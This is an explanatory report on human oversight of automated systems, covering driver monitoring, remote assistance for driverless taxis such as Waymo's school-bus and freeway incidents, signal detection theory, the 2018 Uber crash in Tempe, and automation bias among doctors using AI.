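| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
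| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the European limit for repeated glances. Another warning may not have saved anyone, because he had already received two, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second. Drivers can look back at the road after a warning and then look away again. A stronger response would be to slow the car or withdraw hands-free mode after repeated lapses.

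The NTSB recommended that the US road safety regulator require driver monitoring that adds up glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to allow less speeding. It still considered Ford's combination of camera and steering sensor better than systems that check only the steering wheel. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the investigation ended in March 2026. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

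### When the driver may look away

The driver's job changes considerably between Level 2 and Level 3. UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve Level 3 systems, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. If she does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a safe state, normally by slowing to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting that manoeuvre, unless a severe fault or an imminent collision requires faster action.

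Carmakers have introduced Level 3 in small numbers and for narrow conditions. Honda leased 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. The German version at first worked at up to 60 km/h on suitable motorways, and the company later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in Germany in 2024. Availability varies by model year and country, so a driver has to check what her car is approved to do. In the United States, no fully autonomous car was on sale to the public in March 2026, according to Newsday.

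A driver who confuses the two levels may read a message when she should be watching the road. At Level 2, "hands-free" means only that she can supervise without touching the wheel, though it sounds like permission to stop supervising.

At Level 3 the driver may read a message while the system drives, so she is no longer watching the road herself. If the system detects that it has reached its limit, it issues a request to take over, which brings her attention back. But if its sensors miss a stopped car, there may be no request, and she has no reason to look up. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the system can handle such errors without her.

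## Supervising driverless vehicles from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over when its software cannot handle a situation, so the company's staff help from an office, which may be in another state or country. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the software still controls steering and braking. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's motion directly.

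Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported its findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The office wants stricter standards and the companies want to expand, so both had reasons to be selective.

According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora's remote staff advise its driverless lorries much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. Waymo, whose taxis provide over 400,000 rides a week, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers. A dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's agents do not watch any car continuously.

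### One request for help

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a driverless taxi's lane. The software cannot predict whether the van is about to leave, so it slows or stops the taxi and sends the company a question with camera images. At Waymo, the request goes to an available agent who has passed the test for that kind of question. She looks at the images and answers, or suggests a path around the van. The software checks her suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. The exchange typically takes seconds, and her next request can come from any car that needs help.

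Waymo's letter to Markey gives an example of a delay. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because its software detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for an agent to answer a request. It sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed without an answer, and the company says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Motional says that if one of its cars meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, the car stops and sends an agent a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or replaces it with another, such as two lane changes in a row. If this doesn't work, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out to it.

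An unanswered request for help should not put anyone in danger. Aurora requires its lorries to reach a safe fallback state on their own, for example by pulling off the freeway. But a car that stops in a traffic lane may be safe for its passengers and still block an ambulance.

### Remote driving as a last resort

Waymo and Tesla give their remote staff different powers.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
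| When staff connect to a car | When the car requests help | When the car or a rider requests help |
| What they normally send | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, a new path or destination, or a short low-speed "nudge" |
| Direct control | No remote driving; one tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | As a last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |

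Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely only after everything else has failed and the car's software has granted access. Tesla says in its letter that this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or company representative to reach it. This could matter a great deal if, for example, the car has stopped across a railway line.

Aurora argues for excluding remote driving altogether. If a lorry accepts no remote steering or braking commands, someone who breaks into the system cannot drive it. Tesla relies on encryption, the speed limit and checks on the operator's identity to reduce this risk. Its approach seems reasonable for a taxi that mostly uses city streets, while Aurora's is easier to defend for a heavy lorry on a freeway.

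Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

### How much the delay matters

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the company's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. Markey's office collected figures from the other companies.

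| Company | One-way delay between vehicle and staff |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US) and 250 ms (abroad), medians |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car to staff; 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures given |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the video reached a remote driver with that delay, she would see the car 3.4 metres behind its true position, and her command to brake would take more time to travel back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's 10 mph limit helps because a car at that speed travels only about 2.2 metres even in half a second. But Tesla did not disclose its delays, so nobody outside the company can check whether the limit is low enough.

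Remote assistance is much less sensitive to delay. If an agent takes four seconds to study an image and reply, another car at 30 mph will have moved more than 50 metres. The extra tenth of a second for an overseas agent hardly matters in comparison. Her answer may well be out of date, mostly because she needs time to read and think, so the important safeguard is that the vehicle checks the scene again before it moves.

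Markey's office therefore overstates the importance of the difference between Waymo's two figures. It also acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Its concern about driving licences is better founded. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a licence valid there, not an American one. Waymo trains them on local road rules, but its letter gives no results from that training.

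### How often people intervene

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests would be misleading because the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo also didn't disclose a better measure, the number of answers per thousand miles that changed what a car did.

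The staffing figures do not show how often Waymo's vehicles request help. The company has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, which together drive over four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or about one for every three miles of driving. The true rate is presumably far lower, since no company would plan to keep its staff busy every second, but it could be one request every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

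Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the software got better at passing obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions fell, because other kinds of request may have become more common.

### Whether help on request is supervision

An agent who waits for requests does little of what a supervisor is supposed to do. She doesn't monitor the car, so she cannot notice an error the software doesn't report. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, for example, nothing triggers a request for her help. When a car stops and waits for her approval, she is in the loop for that decision, but she is out of the loop for the rest of the journey.

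Waymo acknowledges in its letter that agents do not watch cars to identify when intervention is needed, and that the software alone is responsible for avoiding collisions. Zoox's staff do monitor its fleet, but the company describes them as outside the loop until a car sends a request. These are reasonable ways to run a fleet if the software is good enough, but they are a poor basis for reassuring the public that a human is supervising each car.

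Continuous watching might not be much better. With 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents, each agent would have to watch about 43 cars. If she divided her attention equally, she would see each one for about 1.4 seconds a minute. She would miss most sudden errors, and the delay would often leave her too little time to correct those she noticed. To watch every car properly, Waymo would need roughly one person per vehicle, about as many as if each car had a driver.

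Passengers can sometimes notice what the software has missed. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade saw the signs and lights and felt the car speed up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The car eventually left the freeway. What a passenger notices does not depend on the car's software, but passengers can help only if they can reach someone with the power to stop the car. Many driverless cars also have nobody inside because they are on their way to collect a passenger.

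The people who are clearly on the loop supervise the whole fleet. They decide where the cars may drive, when to restrict them and when to change the software. They can respond to an error that no car detected, but usually only after it has happened.

### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus loading students on 12 January 2026 had sent a request for help at the right moment but received the wrong answer. The details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that gives no probable cause.

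At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally. The weather was clear and nobody was hurt.

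The software had already stopped, which was the safe choice, and remote assistance made the outcome worse. The five human drivers behaved no better, but their carelessness doesn't excuse a system whose purpose is to avoid such mistakes.

According to Markey's office, every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That claim is most convincing for suggested paths, because the software can check a path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. It can't easily reject a false answer about something it couldn't determine itself. The software queried the agent about the bus's signals because its own reading was uncertain, so it had little to check the answer against.

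Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. Neither problem seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car passed, so an image a second or two old should also have shown them. NTSB does not explain what the agent saw or why they gave that answer.

A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, a far worse outcome than keeping an empty car waiting for perhaps a minute after a mistaken "Yes". Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. This would take more staff time, and both agents might misread the same poor image, but the extra delay would be minor compared with the risk to a child.

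Waymo's software had caused similar violations a few months earlier. In September 2025, the company widely deployed an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and moved off while its signals were still active. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (the US road safety regulator), lists 12 citations linked to this fault. Waymo finished correcting the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

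In both failures, a camera on the bus shows a car stopping, waiting and then driving past. Only Waymo's records show whether the software made the mistake or a person gave it the wrong answer, and the two need different remedies. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing came after the fix. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The inquiry should establish how many of the later violations followed an answer from an agent.

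### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a human agent for confirmation first. By the company's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the outage produced so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

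Each of those requests was sensible on its own. If a single traffic light fails, a person can check it quickly. But a power cut affects many junctions at once, and because every car runs the same software, they all request the same check. The cars then have to wait for the same 70 people, while human drivers, who may be slow or confused at a dead light, do not.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dead traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check. The change is safe only if the software judges these junctions well by itself.

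### How many vehicles one person can help

Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can handle:

fan-out = (time a vehicle runs without help ÷ time a person spends helping it) + 1

Suppose each car needs one 30-second answer per hour and runs without help the rest of the time. One agent can give 120 such answers in an hour, and so can serve 120 cars. A fleet of 3,000 cars would then keep 25 agents busy.

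This is an upper limit because it assumes that requests arrive one after another with no gaps or overlaps, and that agents need no breaks or time to understand each new scene. More elaborate versions of the formula add the time vehicles spend queuing and the time a person needs to understand the scene.

The next table uses Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, but the request rates and the 30-second answers are invented.

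| Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour in total | Agents needed | With 70 agents on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 | Almost no waiting |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 | Very little waiting |
| 2.6 | 7,800 | 65 | About four in ten requests wait, for 6 seconds on average |
| 4 | 12,000 | 100 | The backlog grows at first by 3,600 an hour |

Seventy agents can answer 8,400 requests an hour. Just below that limit, with 65 agents busy, waits are still only a few seconds under the usual textbook assumptions about random arrivals. Just above it, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. A manager who watches only the average waiting time would get very little warning, so the share of agents who are busy is a better measure.

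At four requests per car per hour, the backlog at first grows by one car every second. The growth then slows, because cars waiting for an answer don't run into new problems. In this example the queue levels off with about 900 cars stopped, nearly a third of the fleet. Seventy of them are getting an answer, and the rest wait about six minutes per request. That wait is tolerable for one passenger, but 900 stopped cars could block many junctions.

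A local emergency can produce the same load. If 800 of the 3,000 cars are in a city without power and each requests help every five minutes, while the others still request it once an hour, the company needs 98 agents. Slower answers also add to the load. Even at one request per car per hour, all 70 agents would be busy if the average answer took 84 seconds, and a dark junction full of confused drivers may well take that long to assess.

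Adding staff helps, but a company that keeps enough for a rare emergency pays most of them to do nothing on ordinary days. It can also reduce the number of cars on the road as soon as requests for help start to rise. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and will withdraw vehicles or bring in more staff if necessary. Withdrawing cars early works better than waiting for a backlog, because a car stuck at a junction cannot return to base on its own.

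### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is the clearest example of what help on request can miss. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also submitted by Waymo, attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

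If a car does not recognise a construction zone, nothing about the zone triggers a request for help. The car may also not send a request if it recognises the zone but wrongly gives priority to another hazard, because its software has already selected a response. In both cases, an agent could be available but receive no request.

Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, the day after the second group, and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes. It restricted freeway driving again the day after the Bay Area incidents. New software recognized construction zones better and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that entered a zone, although its report doesn't describe what they could now do. The company began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

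The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic with a manoeuvre called a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, usually to clear the road ahead for workers. Most drivers understand what the police want during a traffic break even if they have never seen one before.

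On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The ban will remain until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It stressed that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

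Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, a problem Waymo was still working to remedy. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

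In the statements that CBS News and Kelety quote, neither the DMV nor Waymo mentions what remote staff did on 5 and 6 November. The cars may never have requested help, or they may have requested it and received a late or mistaken answer. More agents would help with late answers, but not if the cars never sent a request.

Fleet-level supervision could have helped in both cases. Three cars entered the closure on 5 November and seven entered lanes under construction on 18 May. If staff learn at once that the first car has gone into a closed lane, they can bar the rest of the fleet from that stretch of road within minutes. They can do this without watching 3,000 video feeds, but they need some other way to detect the first error, such as a list of planned roadworks, a call from the police or a passenger like Slade.

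### Rules for remote staff

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings in spring 2026. Federal rules do require companies to report certain crashes. Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and adds requirements for training and reporting.

States can go further. California has rules for training remote staff, which Zoox says it follows. Nuro reports that the DMV reviews its remote assistants in California and adds them to its permits. The DMV can also restrict where a company operates, as it did with the freeway ban.

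Otherwise, companies mostly set their own standards. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both arrangements may be safe, since the jobs differ and Aurora has a programme for managing fatigue. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether agents make more mistakes late in a long shift than at the start.

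In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary guide to remote assistance. It covers training and specifies that the vehicle must remain in charge of driving when it receives advice. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against this guide, spending several days at one of its centres. It examined training, procedures and whether agents were advising the vehicles rather than driving them, and confirmed that Waymo followed the guide. Waymo's account of the audit does not report how often agents answer questions wrongly. In January 2026 an agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

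## Noticing that the system is wrong

The remote agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin had been asked a question. Most supervisors get no such prompt and have to find a few wrong outputs among many right ones. Radar operators had a similar problem telling aircraft from random noise. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, describes how people perform at such tasks. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI.

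### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The supervisor catches 70% of the errors but also questions 5% of the correct outputs (the figures are invented).

| | Output is wrong (50) | Output is right (9,950) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor objects | 35 hits | 498 false alarms |
| Supervisor accepts | 15 misses | 9,452 correct acceptances |

She objects 533 times and is right 35 times, or about once in 15. Although she questions only 5% of correct outputs, most of her objections are false alarms because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1.

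The supervisor's objection should therefore normally lead to a second check, such as another reader or a repeat test. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce errors of its own. If the outputs were yes-or-no answers and each of her objections reversed one, 513 would end up wrong instead of 50, even though she would catch most of the system's mistakes.

Her results depend on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

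d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this supervisor, d′ is about 2.2. Someone who guessed would score zero. If her sensitivity stays the same and only her criterion changes, she gets these results:

| How readily she objects | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Justified objections |
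|---|---|---|---|---|
| On slight evidence | 45 | 5 | 1,864 | 1 in 42 |
| As in the example | 35 | 15 | 498 | 1 in 15 |
| On strong evidence only | 17 | 33 | 50 | 1 in 4 |

A manager who tells her to be more careful may only move her up the table, where she catches more errors but also raises many more false alarms. To catch more errors without adding those false alarms, she needs better information, more skill or more time.

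Unfair outputs are harder to count because, as Langer and colleagues point out, somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Two supervisors with different standards would disagree about which 50 outputs are wrong, so nobody could say which had the better hit rate.

### Why people drift towards accepting everything

Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for a given set of costs. The supervisor should object when

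(chance of this evidence if the output is wrong ÷ chance of it if the output is right) > 199 × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, she should object only when the evidence is more than 199 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, she should object as soon as the evidence is more likely with a wrong output than with a right one.

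If each objection takes the supervisor ten minutes, she spends about two and a half hours for every error she finds, and she may have to justify the delay to colleagues. The patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error, and the supervisor may never hear of it. If she accepts everything, she will still be right 99.5% of the time. Her experience therefore encourages her to require stronger evidence before objecting than the patient would want.

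Checking every output thoroughly is seldom realistic. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline marks, or at the kinds of answer they expected the AI to get wrong. That is a sensible use of limited time, but the workshops were about what people wanted and did not establish that they caught more errors this way.

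Laboratory results are also hard to apply to ordinary work because errors are rarer there. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms shown to radiologists came from women with cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. A person who expects a problem in half of cases has good reason to use a different criterion from someone who expects one in 200.

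### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and reported the occasional double step. They began to miss more of the double steps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

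Researchers still dispute why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Some think continuous watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than they recover. Others think the task is too dull to hold attention, so the mind turns to something else. Some people may also see the signals as well as before but, after a long period without any, expect fewer and demand more evidence, which is a change in their criterion rather than their sensitivity. The right remedy depends on the cause, since rest should help a tired supervisor but would do little for one who has stopped expecting errors.

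Supervisors of reliable systems can also become complacent, which means they pay too little attention to the system, usually because it seldom fails. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) surveys this research, drawing on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and older experiments in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation failed less often. Halving a system's error rate may therefore prevent less than half the harm, because the supervisor may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

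### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and the only operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

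| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving normally at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still with no conflict | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
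| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Begins to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and the operators routinely encountered them.

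Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. In signal detection terms, the company gave the software a strict criterion and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. But the software did not alert her when the suppression began. It first sounded an alert a second later, too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

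The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The street was lit, and a police officer who drove the same car there four nights later could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew where to look, so the test is better evidence that the pedestrian was visible than of how soon an ordinary driver would have seen her.

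The operator had placed her phone low in the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

Earlier in the trip, the software had sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. So she could respond to an alarm, but when the software misjudged the pedestrian, no alarm sounded until it was too late.

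The operator broke Uber's rule against using a phone, so this was more than a mind wandering during dull work. The NTSB still regards long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. A company that relies on people to monitor such a system should expect some of them to stop paying attention.

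The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its road tests. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator took over the second person's note-taking on a tablet.

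Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had effectively removed both an automatic safeguard and a human one, so it relied more heavily on the remaining person.

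### When people see the evidence and accept the wrong answer

The operator in Tempe missed the error because she was looking elsewhere. In experiments on automation bias, people usually have the evidence in front of them and still accept a wrong answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known example in radiology, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

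| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI system was simulated and no patient was at risk, so the percentages do not predict what happens in a clinic. The AI was also wrong on an unrealistic 30% of the later scans, which gave the radiologists far more reason for suspicion than a product that was wrong once in 200 cases would.

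In a smaller study, experience offered more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experts are immune.

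Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

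The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about twice as large, or 28 points.

The comparison group in this trial had error-free advice, although KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the research, says that accuracy fell by 14 points compared with unassisted doctors. Some of that difference may therefore reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, people performed significantly worse with wrong AI advice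 than with no help.

Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from doctors' notes whether they had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance, which suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

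People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting information because it comes from an algorithm. Five radiology societies warn of this "algorithm aversion" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. If a hospital only warns its staff against automation bias, they may miss fewer of the system's errors but reject more of its correct outputs, without getting better at telling the two apart.

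### Are people and AI better together?

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better.

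We would expect this from signal detection theory. A person who is less accurate than the system can improve its results only by recognising the cases in which it is wrong. If she cannot, her overrides will replace more right answers than wrong ones.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases, some doctors with a language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access to the model therefore gained very little from it, even though it did better on the test than they did.

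Newer work is somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later randomised trial found a modest improvement when doctors used GPT-4 and received patient information in stages. Other studies suggest larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when AI is built into a collaborative workflow. These results concern doctors who use AI as an adviser, so they are weaker evidence about supervisors who intervene only occasionally.

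Average accuracy is also an incomplete test of a safeguard. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be well worth having if she prevents one fatal dose. Justifying her role on those grounds requires evidence that she catches dangerous errors in particular, which average accuracy does not measure.

### Alerts and displayed uncertainty

An alert helps by showing the supervisor where to look. Suppose a separate check in the first example flags 90% of the 50 errors and 2% of the correct outputs. It flags 244 outputs, of which 45, almost one in five, are wrong. If the supervisor examines only these and judges them as accurately as before, she catches about 32 errors and raises 10 false alarms. About three in four of her objections are justified, up from one in 15.

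The check gives her false confidence in the outputs it doesn't flag. Five of those 9,756 outputs are wrong, and she will almost certainly stop looking for them. The calculation also assumes that her judgement is independent of the check. If both are bad at the same kind of case, adding the alert will help much less.

Alerts must also come early enough, and the one in Tempe came too late. After the crash, Uber fitted a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator had looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to the operator's manager. This alert is more useful because it doesn't depend on the driving software detecting its own mistake. But the NTSB gives no figures on how well it kept operators attentive, and a person can look at the road without noticing what is wrong.

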